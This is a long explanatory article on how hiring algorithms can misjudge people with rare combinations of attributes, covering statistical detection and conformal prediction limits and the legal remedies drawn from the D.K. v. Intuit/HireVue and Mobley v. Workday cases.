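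More advanced detectors can also miss unusual combinations of common features. *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity* (2025) describes one built on a type of neural network in which each adjustable function takes a single input. It captures how common each feature is but struggles with how features occur together. The paper's remedy is to divide the training data into smaller parts that the detector can describe well enough one feature at a time.

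A system could detect that a person has a rare combination of attributes by counting how many records share that exact combination. This works if the list of attributes is short, but with a long list almost everyone's combination is rare, so the system would flag almost everyone.

Most detectors for neural networks examine the trained model's response to a case, and do no counting. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that this approach can't work reliably. Some of these detectors measure how far a case lies from the training data, using the features the model has learned. But a model learns only the features that help with its task. The researchers trained one on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A standard distance measure rated a dog as less familiar than a picture of a known kind only 53.7%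 of the time, barely better than chance, because the model's training hadn't required it to tell cats from dogs. A hiring model could similarly represent the woman as just another applicant with a career gap.

Other detectors flag low-confidence predictions. They catch many people who resemble those in the training data but whose outcomes are hard to predict, and they miss unfamiliar people who receive confident scores. The second error is a particular danger for people with rare combinations of attributes. A model that subtracts points separately for age, disability and a career gap gives its lowest scores to people with all three, so its predictions appear most confident for the people it was trained on least. Li and colleagues found that larger models and more training data didn't remove the problem. Their experiments used images, and it is unknown how often these detectors miss unusual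 job applicants.

### Reporting a range with conformal prediction

A tool can also report how uncertain it is about everyone. *Conformal prediction* turns a model's single prediction into a range that contains the true value at a chosen rate, whatever the model or the shape of the data. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes the most common version. Suppose a tool predicts job performance on a scale from 0 to 100.

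1. The developer sets aside people with known performance whom the model hasn't seen, for example 999 employees.
2. For each of them, she calculates the difference between predicted and actual performance, ignoring its sign.
3. She sorts the differences and, for 90% coverage, takes the 900th smallest. Suppose it is 12 points.
4. The range for a new applicant is the prediction plus or minus 12 points, so a prediction of 70 becomes 58 to 82.

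The only assumption is that the new applicant comes from the same population as the 999. Her error is then equally likely to fall at any position among theirs, so there is a 90% chance that it is no larger than the 900th smallest.

That 90% is an average over all applicants. The ranges can be right for 90,000 of the 100,000 applicants and still be wrong for all twelve women, in which case coverage for everyone else is 90.01%. Barber and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose forecasts are right for 95% of patients overall but for none under 25.

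Ideally, each person's predicted range would have a 90% chance of containing their true outcome. Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that no method can usefully guarantee this without further assumptions. As Barber and colleagues restate the result, any method that guarantees it must give ranges of infinite average width to people whose exact features essentially never recur. Unless we assume that similar people have similar outcomes, the data can't rule out a sudden jump in outcomes at one person's exact combination of features. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) still describes these limits as fundamental.

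Barber and colleagues then tried a weaker requirement, 90% coverage in every possible group above a minimum size. A crude way to achieve this is to make the ranges so wide that hardly anyone falls outside them. To protect every group of twelve among 100,000 applicants, the overall rate of misses could be at most

$$0.10 \times 0.00012 = 0.000012,$$

or about one applicant in 83,000. The developer would need at least that many people with known outcomes to calculate the range, and it would probably cover most of the scale. The paper proves that no method can do essentially better for all possible groups at once.

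Guarantees for groups chosen in advance are more practical. If the company had performance records for twelve women with this combination, it could calculate a range from the model's errors for those women alone. For 90% coverage, it would use the 12th smallest error, which is the largest. For 95%, it would need the 13th smallest, which doesn't exist, so the range would be infinite.

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, extend this to groups that overlap, such as women and disabled people. Their basic method guarantees at least 90% coverage in each listed group, and at most

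$$0.90 + \frac{\text{number of groups}}{\text{expected number of group members in the data}}.$$

The upper limit matters because a method can always reach 90% coverage by making its ranges uselessly wide. With 140 groups and 100,000 records, coverage for a group of 10,000 is at most 91.4%. For the twelve women, the last term is 140/12, so the limit is far above 100% and doesn't restrict their coverage. A shorter list gives medium-sized groups a tighter limit. If the developer lists only five groups, including the 600 disabled women over 55, coverage for those women is at most 90.8%. The same paper has a randomised version that achieves exactly 90% in every listed group, but the width of an applicant's range then depends partly on chance.

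If the outcome is whether someone does the job well, the method returns "yes", "no" or both. An employer could have a person decide whenever it returns "both". The woman with the career gap would benefit only if the developer had listed a group defined by what is unusual about her.

### Who gets referred to a human reviewer

A tool *abstains* when it leaves a decision to a person. Suppose the company's recruiters have time to review 1,000 of the 100,000 applications. The rule for choosing those 1,000 determines whether a recruiter reviews the woman's application.

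| Reason for referral | Does it catch her? | Who else it sends to review |
|---|---|---|
| Score close to the threshold | Only if her score happens to be close | Mostly familiar borderline applicants |
| Several models disagree | Not if they share the same mistake | Mostly borderline applicants |
| One unusual trait | No | People with a single rare trait |
| Few records with the same combination | Yes, if her attributes are on the list | Almost everyone, if the list is long |
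| She asks for a review | Yes, if she knows that a tool rejected her | Confident or well-informed applicants |

The company would serve her best by using the fourth rule with a short list and also accepting requests. It would need records of the attributes on the list, which it often lacks.

Referral helps only if the reviewers decide better than the tool. If the tool decides correctly for 70% of the referred applicants and the recruiters do so for 75%, review produces 50 more correct decisions per thousand; if the recruiters manage only 65%, it produces 50 fewer. A recruiter who sees only the same form and the tool's score has little basis for doing better, but phoning the woman to learn the reason for the gap would provide information the tool didn't have.

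Human reviewers also have biases. Singh and Castillo cite research from 2025 showing that laypeople and experts tend to overestimate the risk that someone will reoffend. The company could check its recruiters by interviewing a random sample of the referred applicants they rejected. Twelve women would be too few to show whether review works for their group, but a check across all 1,000 referrals could show whether it works at all.

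Even accurate review can burden the people it is meant to protect. If the company fills half of its places in the first week and review takes two weeks, the referred applicants compete for the places that are left. A rule based on rarity would send all twelve women to this slower queue, but only about 1% of everyone else. A recruiter who sees the label "unusual application" may also look for something wrong with the application. In fraud detection, an unusual profile may itself be the reason for an investigation.

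The company can reduce these disadvantages by holding places open until the reviews are finished and by mixing referred applications with ordinary ones, so that recruiters don't know which ones were referred. An auditor should count referral as a separate outcome and compare waiting times and final selection rates between groups.

### Giving the benefit of the doubt

An easier alternative is to use the prediction most favourable to the person. Singh and Castillo tested this in Catalonia by giving each prisoner the lowest risk score from any of their 78 models. Among prisoners who did not reoffend, the share wrongly labelled as future reoffenders fell from 43.0% with their basic scoring model to 27.8%. Among those who did reoffend, the share missed rose from 17.0% to 31.1%. In the test group, that meant about 200 fewer people wrongly labelled and nearly 80 more reoffenders missed.

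Overall accuracy rose from 64.6% to 71.2%, but part of this gain came from a difference between the training and test data. About 55% of the people in the training data had reoffended, compared with 29% in the test data, so the models tended to predict too much reoffending, and any method that lowered scores would have helped. The same method might reduce the accuracy of a tool whose training data matched its population.

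Their main argument is about who should bear the burden of uncertainty. Prisoners can't see the scoring rule and lack the means to show that an equally good model would have treated them better. Using the lowest score from any of the equally good models is like granting every prisoner a successful appeal automatically. The result depends on how many models the developer builds, because each new one can lower the minimum score but never raise it. The policy also doesn't help someone whom every model misjudges in the same way, and in hiring, giving a place to an applicant whose score is uncertain means that another applicant doesn't get it.

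### The right to be an exception

All these methods leave some people whom nobody can identify as misjudged. Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, argue that decision-makers owe them something anyway. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers train and evaluate models on averages, so every model is wrong for some people.
2. Which people those are depends on choices such as the training data and the measure of error, and is no fault of theirs.
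3. Nobody can list the exceptions in advance. A developer who could would correct the model.
4. High average accuracy therefore doesn't establish that a model suits a particular person.
5. Anyone who may seriously harm a person owes her consideration as an individual, in proportion to the harm.
6. So a decision-maker may not presume that the model suits her, and may act on a harmful recommendation only after taking due care to exclude the possibility that she is an exception.

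The argument's moral force comes from its fifth premise, which Cen and Raghavan base on human dignity and on American death penalty cases. In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the Supreme Court rejected mandatory death sentences because a court must consider the character and record of the individual offender. The third premise is too strong. An employer can't list the exceptions, but it can tell that a model is more likely to be wrong about someone with few similar records. That strengthens the case for examining her application more closely.

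Due care involves weighing how serious the harm is, how far the model takes account of the person's circumstances, and how uncertain the prediction remains. Each added detail about a person leaves fewer similar people to learn from, and some uncertainty would remain even with complete information, so more detail is not enough. Cen and Raghavan imagine the extreme case of confining a newborn for life because a model predicts that the child will commit murder, which no amount of information available at birth could justify.

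A person can invoke the right without proving that the model was wrong about her, which a rejected applicant can seldom do. A judge who sentenced people by tossing a coin would violate the right even when the coin gave the correct sentence. A careful decision can respect the right and still be mistaken, so disliking the result isn't grounds for a claim. The proposed procedure is modelled on American employment discrimination law. The applicant first shows that the employer neglected one of the three considerations. The employer can reply that doing better would take significant resources or harm others disproportionately, and the applicant can answer with a workable alternative.

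The employer's reply is meant to address the objection about the staff time that review requires. At 20 minutes each, reviewing all 100,000 applications would take 33,000 hours, or about a year's work for 20 full-time employees. Reviewing 1,000 would take 333 hours. The right requires more care only as the harm grows, but Cen and Raghavan don't specify how many hours a given harm justifies, and they leave the measurement of harm to others.

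People could also game such a right by claiming a rare combination of attributes. Applicants would have a reason to do this if the combination guaranteed a better score, but a much weaker one if it brought only a second look, in which a recruiter could ask for evidence. This is a reason to prefer review to automatic benefit of the doubt wherever people can easily change what they report.

A harder objection is that human judgement may be no better. Legislators introduced mandatory sentences, for example, partly because judges were inconsistent. Cen and Raghavan reply that those rules moved discretion to prosecutors, who used it out of public view. They accept that people also generalise, but point out that different employers make different mistakes, so an applicant rejected by one may be accepted by another, while a popular hiring model can reject the same person at every employer that uses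 it. This reply is weaker if employers share a prejudice, as they may about older disabled women.

The principle of causing less harm when in doubt also doesn't clearly settle whom to choose when places are limited. Rejecting the woman harms her, but accepting her means rejecting someone else whose score may be just as uncertain. The right is easier to apply to bail or benefits, where a favourable decision for one person needn't harm another. In hiring, it supports a duty to gather information before rejecting someone, especially when the information is easy to get. For example, a recruiter could ask the woman about her career gap in a five-minute call.

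## What evidence an affected person can obtain

D.K. is a Deaf Native American woman of the Pawnee people. In 2024 the software company Intuit turned her down for promotion after she recorded a video interview on HireVue, a hiring platform. Bloomberg Law's *Intuit, HireVue Accused of AI Job Bias Against Deaf Woman* (2025) reports that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed claims for her with Colorado's civil rights agency and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) on 19 March 2025. She had collected a good deal of evidence about her own treatment but almost none about other people like her.

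### What D.K. knew when she complained

The following allegations come from the ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination*. D.K. had worked for Intuit each tax season since late 2019 and earned a bonus every year. For three seasons she answered questions that the roughly 400 tax associates on her team could not resolve, and supervisors praised her communication. A manager on the hiring team encouraged her to apply for the promotion.

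A deaf employee at Intuit knew that speech software had trouble with her accent. In her first year, Intuit used software to measure how closely she followed a script on customer calls. The software failed to recognise some of her words and recorded her as straying from the script. Intuit moved her from phone calls to text chat instead of fixing the measure. In 2023 she warned the chair of Intuit's accessibility team that HireVue's platform might exclude disabled applicants.

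Before her own interview, she emailed Intuit to ask for a human captioner so she could follow the recorded questions. Intuit replied that she could turn on subtitles in the software. She found no such option and had to rely on her web browser's automatic captions. Six weeks after the rejection, she received an email advising her to give more concise answers and "practice active listening".

Her lawyers also cite published research. One study found that several speech recognition systems performed ten times worse for deaf and hard of hearing people, getting half of their words wrong on average. Other studies found more errors for Black, Latino and Indigenous speakers than for white speakers. The lawyers argue that these problems compound each other, but cite no study of people who are both deaf and Indigenous.

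D.K. had no statistics on how the platform treated people like her. Her lawyers could say only that they believed the people Intuit promoted were not deaf or Indigenous. She had asked for her personnel file in October 2024, and by the time of the complaint Intuit had sent only a few documents.

Both companies deny the claims. HireVue's chief executive told HR Dive, a trade publication, that Intuit "did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment". Intuit called the allegations baseless and said it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates. The legal organisation Public Justice helped file the complaint. Its case page, *D.K. v. Intuit/Hirevue*, mentions no finding or settlement.

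### What one refusal proves

Suppose one of the nine women whom the hiring tool rejected has a 10% suspicion that it harms women like her, meaning that it rejects 75% of them instead of 50%. Her own rejection should make her more suspicious, because rejections are more common if she is right. Bayes' rule gives the amount:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{rejection} \mid \text{harm})}{P(\text{rejection} \mid \text{no harm})} = \frac{0.10}{0.90} \times \frac{0.75}{0.50} = \frac{1}{6}.$$

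Odds of 1 to 6 are a probability of about 14%. If she learned the outcomes of all twelve women, nine rejections and three recommendations, she would instead multiply the old odds by

$$\left(\frac{0.75}{0.50}\right)^{9} \times \left(\frac{0.25}{0.50}\right)^{3} \approx 4.8,$$

which raises her suspicion to about 35%. In an American civil case, she would have to show that harm was more likely than not.

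| Suspicion beforehand | After her own rejection | After the outcomes of all twelve |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 5% |
| 10% | 14% | 35% |
| 50% | 60% | 83% |

A refusal is even weaker evidence when most applicants are refused. If an employer rejects 90% of all applicants, and a woman suspects with 10% probability that its tool rejects everyone like her, her own rejection should raise that probability to only 11%.

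If five employers refuse her independently, her suspicion should rise from 10% to 46%. But the employers may share a model, as Bommasani and colleagues found with 42 of the pymetrics models. Five refusals from one shared model are a single piece of evidence, and should raise her suspicion only to 14%.

How the tool handled her own application can be stronger evidence than all twelve outcomes. Suppose she obtains the transcript of her video interview and finds half the words wrong. If she would find this 90% of the time when the tool harms people like her, and 10% of the time when it doesn't, her suspicion that it does harm them should rise from 10% to 50%. The percentages are invented, but they show why an applicant with a rare combination of attributes should look for evidence of the mechanism before statistics. D.K.'s inaccurate script measure is evidence of this kind, though it came from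 different software.

### Finding out whether a tool was involved

If HireVue's statement is right, research on speech recognition has no bearing on D.K.'s score. She had inferred from the feedback's generic wording and the sender's address that software analysed her interview. Applicants often have to rely on such clues. A rejection within hours of applying suggests that no person read the application, but the employer may have used a fixed rule, such as requiring a licence, rather than machine learning.

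An applicant who knows which vendor an employer uses still doesn't know which features were on, because employers can switch them on and off. Workday, which sells recruitment software, said in a lawsuit against it that, of the employers named by applicants who had joined the case, 112 had enabled one of the disputed AI features and nearly 500 had not. On those figures, if an applicant knows only that an employer uses Workday, the chance that such a feature was on is less than one in five.

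Some laws require employers to tell applicants about these tools without being asked. New York City's Local Law 144 does so for the tools it covers. Illinois has required employers since 2020 to give notice and get consent before using AI to analyse a video interview, but D.K. worked in Colorado. Where no notice is required, an applicant can ask the employer in writing which software it used, which features were on and whether a person reviewed the result. The answer won't establish harm, but the applicant can use it to decide which other evidence to seek.

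### Access to data and explanations

In the European Union, a rejected applicant can request a copy of her personal data under Article 15 of the GDPR. The request is normally free, and the company has a month to answer, or three months in complicated cases. The reply may include her score, an interview transcript or a recruiter's notes. If software made the decision, she is also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

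The EU's highest court explained what this means in a case about an Austrian woman. A mobile phone operator had refused her a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The information it sent suggested that her credit was very good, so it did not explain the refusal.

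According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company must describe the procedure it actually applied clearly enough for the person to understand which of her data it used and how. Giving her the algorithm is not enough. The court suggested that a company could tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

Such an explanation could be excellent evidence for the woman with the two-year career gap. If the company had to tell her that the tool scored her at 42% and would have scored her at 55% without the gap, she would know how much the gap lowered her score without having to find anyone like her. She would still have to show that the gap resulted from disability and did not predict worse work. The explanation also would not show how the tool treats other women with her attributes.

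An affected person also cannot easily check whether an explanation is true. An expert in the Austrian case proposed that the agency also disclose the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after the woman's score. Such a list could reveal inconsistent treatment, but it contains other people's data. The Court of Justice ruled that a company that wants to withhold trade secrets or other people's data must give the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the applicant may see. National law may not automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved.

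The right to an explanation of the logic covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so an employer may argue that a recruiter made the final choice. The court's 2023 SCHUFA ruling on credit scores made that argument harder. According to Mondaq, a score counts as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. An applicant may need evidence of how often recruiters depart from the tool's recommendation, which only the employer is likely to have.

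Under Article 86 of the AI Act, someone who suffers a significant adverse decision based on a high-risk system can ask the organisation using it to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right can apply even when a person took part in the decision. It is unclear whether job applicants can use it yet, because a law amending the Act took effect in July 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus AI*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, the general start date of 2 August 2026 still stands and the amendment delays only certain duties and kinds of system. Article 86 is outside the chapter that contains the delayed duties, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the date for those used in employment. Until then, a GDPR request is the safer choice.

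The United States has no equivalent general right. Lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit, but employers do not have to explain a rejection. The Fair Credit Reporting Act regulates companies that compile reports on people for lenders and employers. An employer that plans to reject someone because of such a report must first give her a copy, and she can dispute errors. In January 2026 job applicants sued Eightfold, a hiring software company, arguing that its scores count as these reports. If courts agree, an applicant could enforce a right to see her score without proving discrimination or producing statistics, though she could not learn from the score alone why it was low.

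### Testing the tool herself

An applicant can run a paired test by submitting her application twice with one detail changed. Suppose the tool rejects her with a career gap and recommends her without it. If the tool always returns the same result for the same input, this one pair shows that the gap affected her result. If it rejects both versions, she learns less, because the gap might have lowered a score that would have been below the threshold anyway.

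When people are involved or the tool's answers vary, one pair proves little. If the detail made no difference, then whenever the two versions got different results, each would be equally likely to win. With five such pairs, the same version would win every time in 6.3% of tests, which is not quite statistically significant. With six, the figure is

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{6} \approx 3.1\%.$$

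If only one pair in five gives different results, she would need about 30 pairs to get six that differ, and all six would have to favour the same version. At half an hour each, those 60 applications would take 30 hours. The employer might also notice the duplicates, and she could later lose the job over false statements in an application. She may do better to persuade a disability organisation or a university to run the test with fictitious applicants.

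Testing how a voice affects the result is harder than changing a line on a form. D.K. could have asked a hearing colleague to record the same answers word for word. If the platform scored only transcripts, a difference in the result would point to speech recognition. If it or a recruiter also assessed the video, the speakers' faces and manner could explain the difference. She could run her own recording through a commercial speech recogniser for little money and count the errors, but HireVue's recogniser might make different ones.

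The vendor could easily do a better test by running her stored application again with one detail changed. Bommasani and colleagues did something similar with the pymetrics models. They calculated each applicant's result for every position and found that at least one model would have recommended each applicant. An applicant's lawyer could ask a court to order the vendor to run the one-detail test. It would work well for a career gap but poorly for an accent, which no single field records.

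### Pooling cases in Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's AI tools and was rejected every time, as Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*.

The plaintiffs say that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. If each of 100 applications independently had that chance of success, the probability of receiving no offers would be about 0.04%. If the chance were 2%, that probability would be 13%. Mobley's results therefore suggest that his chance of an offer was well below average, but they can't show whether the cause was discrimination, his qualifications or his choice of jobs.

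Joining with others let him raise a question he could never answer from his own record. In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin allowed him to notify other applicants aged 40 and over and invite them to join his age discrimination claim. Workday objected that applicants had different qualifications and that employers used its tools differently. The judge reasoned in her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) that everyone in the group shared the main question, whether Workday's system puts people over 40 at a disadvantage. The standard at this stage was low, and she did not decide that question.

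In earlier rulings, the court rejected the claim that Workday was an employment agency but accepted that it could be liable as its customers' agent, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). Being able to sue a vendor helps people with rare combinations of attributes, because a vendor has data from many employers. If the twelve women's combination made up 0.012% of Workday's applications, about 43,000 applications in 2024 would have come from people with that combination. Even 1% of those would be enough to detect a ten-point gap.

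However, someone would need to know which applications were theirs. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes Workday's court papers of 10 November 2026. According to Workday, more than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, but the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained do not include it. Workday also argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of these people, and that employers made the decisions. It asked the judge to break up the group and to refuse a wider class action over race, sex, age and disability. She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

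Workday points out that applicants in the case reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, whether or not employers had switched on the disputed features. This is weak evidence that the features are harmless. People join such a case because employers rejected them, so they will mostly report rejections either way. A useful test would compare selection rates for all older applicants at employers with and without the features, allowing for differences between the jobs.

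Pooling also broadens the claim to cover everyone over 40, so losing that claim would not show that older disabled women were treated fairly.

Workday told Fortune (2025) that its tools compare applicants' qualifications with those an employer wants and are not trained to identify race, age or disability. One plaintiff, who has asthma and has survived cancer, alleges that the tools can infer health problems from employment gaps and signs of medical leave. *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, from the law firm Duane Morris, explains that the court let the plaintiff add this claim in June 2026 but did not rule on its substance, which Workday had not yet challenged.

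An applicant who joins such a case risks little of her own money, and the lawyers can demand records that an individual would not see. But she may wait years for a decision. Nearly four years after Mobley sued, no court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

### What regulators and researchers can add

A complaint to the EEOC is free, and investigators can demand an employer's records, including records on other applicants. According to Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, the agencies investigate a complaint like D.K.'s and can try to bring about a settlement if they find cause. If settlement fails, she has 90 days to sue after receiving a letter that permits it. She can also ask for the letter if they find no cause.

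Federal law allows 300 days to file in states with their own enforcement agency, such as Colorado, and usually 180 days elsewhere. D.K. filed within the Colorado limit, 218 days after her rejection. An applicant who waits for others to come forward can miss the deadline and lose her claim.

The EEOC has become less useful for complaints about algorithms. It supported Mobley early in his case and cited its AI guidance, which it later deleted, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. European data protection authorities have broad powers to obtain data from companies, including material the companies won't show an applicant. They mainly enforce data protection law, though, so an applicant may also need help from an equality body.

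Researchers can examine a vendor's whole record if the vendor allows it. Bommasani and colleagues' agreement with pymetrics gave the company no veto over their work but protected its confidential information. Their access ended in December 2025. They recommend that governments create new ways for independent researchers to study hiring algorithms. Even with full access, they could not have told a deaf Pawnee woman how the models treated people like her, because most applicants' records did not include race.

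### Which legal claims need statistics

For someone with a rare combination, the choice of legal claim matters because some claims require evidence about a group and others don't.

| Claim | Statistics | Main thing she must show |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact (US) | Usually essential | A particular practice caused a significant gap for a protected group |
| Test that screens out a disabled person (US) | Helpful | The test screened her out because of her disability |
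| Failure to accommodate (US) | None | The employer refused a reasonable adjustment that she needed |
| Missing credit-reporting notice (US) | None | The score legally counts as a consumer report |
| Indirect discrimination (EU) | Helpful | Facts that suggest a particular disadvantage |

*Disparate impact* means that an apparently neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group. The claimant doesn't have to prove intent, which makes the theory suitable for claims about algorithms. Mobley's case proceeded on this theory after the judge rejected his claim that Workday meant to discriminate. But it is the least suitable theory for a tiny group. If an employer rejects 90% of all applicants, fewer than 35 people with the claimant's combination of attributes can't produce a statistically significant result, as the earlier calculation showed.

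The federal government has also largely stopped enforcing this part of the law. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, and that September the EEOC told staff to close pending complaints that relied on disparate impact alone. The law firm Fisher Phillips expected few or no new federal cases and more claims by state agencies and private plaintiffs. Applicants can still sue because the order did not repeal Title VII, but they must pay for the statistical work themselves or find lawyers who will. States, meanwhile, are strengthening protections. Since October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*).

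The race claim in D.K.'s complaint rests on disparate impact under Title VII. Her disability claims don't, so she could win them without knowing how any other deaf person fared. The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) prohibits tests and selection criteria that screen out "an individual with a disability", as well as those that screen out a group, unless the employer shows that they are job-related and necessary for the business.

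Another part of the ADA fits her case even more closely. It requires an employer to choose and give tests so that the results reflect a disabled applicant's skills and not her impaired hearing or speech, unless the test is meant to measure hearing or speech. Intuit could argue that a manager has to communicate well and that the interview measured this. D.K. could answer that she had already supported hundreds of colleagues, largely by text message, and that her supervisors praised how she did it.

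Her claim about captions needs the least evidence. She has to show that she asked for an adjustment, that it was reasonable, and that Intuit did not provide it or an effective alternative. Her emails are most of the proof. HireVue's statement that Intuit used no AI assessment does not rebut this claim, because she needed to understand the questions regardless of whether software or a person judged her answers. Winning might get her a new assessment or compensation, but it would not establish that the platform misjudged her. An applicant who expects difficulty with an automated interview should therefore ask for an adjustment in writing beforehand.

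### Shifting the burden of proof in Europe

Under European law, a claimant need only establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and the employer must then prove that there was none. Indirect discrimination covers a neutral practice that "would put" people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, so a court can consider a practice's likely effect before enough people have been harmed to demonstrate it. Studies of deaf speech together with a garbled transcript might be enough to raise the presumption, though the law sets no fixed level of probability for it.

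Galina Meister, a Russian-born engineer in her forties, had almost no evidence when she alleged that a German company had discriminated against her by sex, age and ethnic origin. The company had twice rejected her without an interview for a job that matched her qualifications, and would not say whom it had hired or why. In 2012 the EU Court of Justice held that she had no right to see the other candidate's file, but that a national court could count the company's refusal to disclose anything as one of the facts supporting a presumption of discrimination. A written request for information is therefore worth sending even if the employer ignores it.

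Once the burden shifts, the employer must deal with the shortage of data. The employer would have to explain the criteria, produce the transcript or rerun the application, which is the evidence the applicant originally wanted.

### Claims that combine several grounds

Courts differ on whether a claimant can win when a practice harms only people with a combination of attributes. US law is clearest when one statute covers all the attributes. In 2020 the federal appeals court that covers Colorado heard a case against a casino that had laid off many of its older workers. The court allowed women over 40 to claim under Title VII that the casino had discriminated against them as older women, both intentionally and through disparate impact.

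D.K.'s lawyers call her treatment intersectional discrimination, but her combination is harder because Title VII covers race, the ADA covers disability, and each federal statute has its own tests and defences. State law can avoid this problem. California's employment discrimination statute covers race, sex, age and disability together, and since 2025 it has explicitly protected combinations of them. In the June 2026 ruling, the judge in Mobley's case let people outside California pursue claims under that statute because they allege that Workday designed and ran its tools from its California headquarters. If the ruling stands, an older disabled woman in another state might be able to bring a single claim for age, disability and sex discrimination against a California vendor.

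EU law is less favourable to claims based on a combination of attributes. David Parris, a gay lecturer in Dublin, belonged to a pension scheme that would pay his partner a survivor's pension only if they had married or formed a civil partnership before he was 60. Ireland did not recognise civil partnerships until 2011, when he was 64. The rule therefore shut out gay people above a certain age. In 2016 the Court of Justice found no discrimination by sexual orientation alone or by age alone, and held that combining the two could not create a new kind of discrimination. The reasoning resembles the Missouri court's in the General Motors case. A 2023 directive on pay transparency recognises discrimination on combined grounds, but only in pay and only when sex is one of the grounds.

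In Britain, Parliament passed a provision on combined discrimination in the Equality Act 2010, but no government had brought it into force by 2025. It covers direct discrimination on two grounds at most, so it would not fit a tool that disadvantages people with a particular combination of four attributes. Even without the provision, tribunals have sometimes considered more than one ground together. In 2009 an appeal tribunal upheld claims by a soldier from St Vincent, a single mother whom the army expected to be available at all hours. Immigration rules stopped her from bringing a relative to Britain to look after her child. The tribunal considered the effects of her sex and national origin together, although she had brought a separate claim for each.

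D.K.'s lawyers protected her against this uncertainty by alleging discrimination because of race "and/or" disability throughout the complaint. If the agencies find no evidence about Deaf Pawnee women as a group, she can still win on her disability alone.
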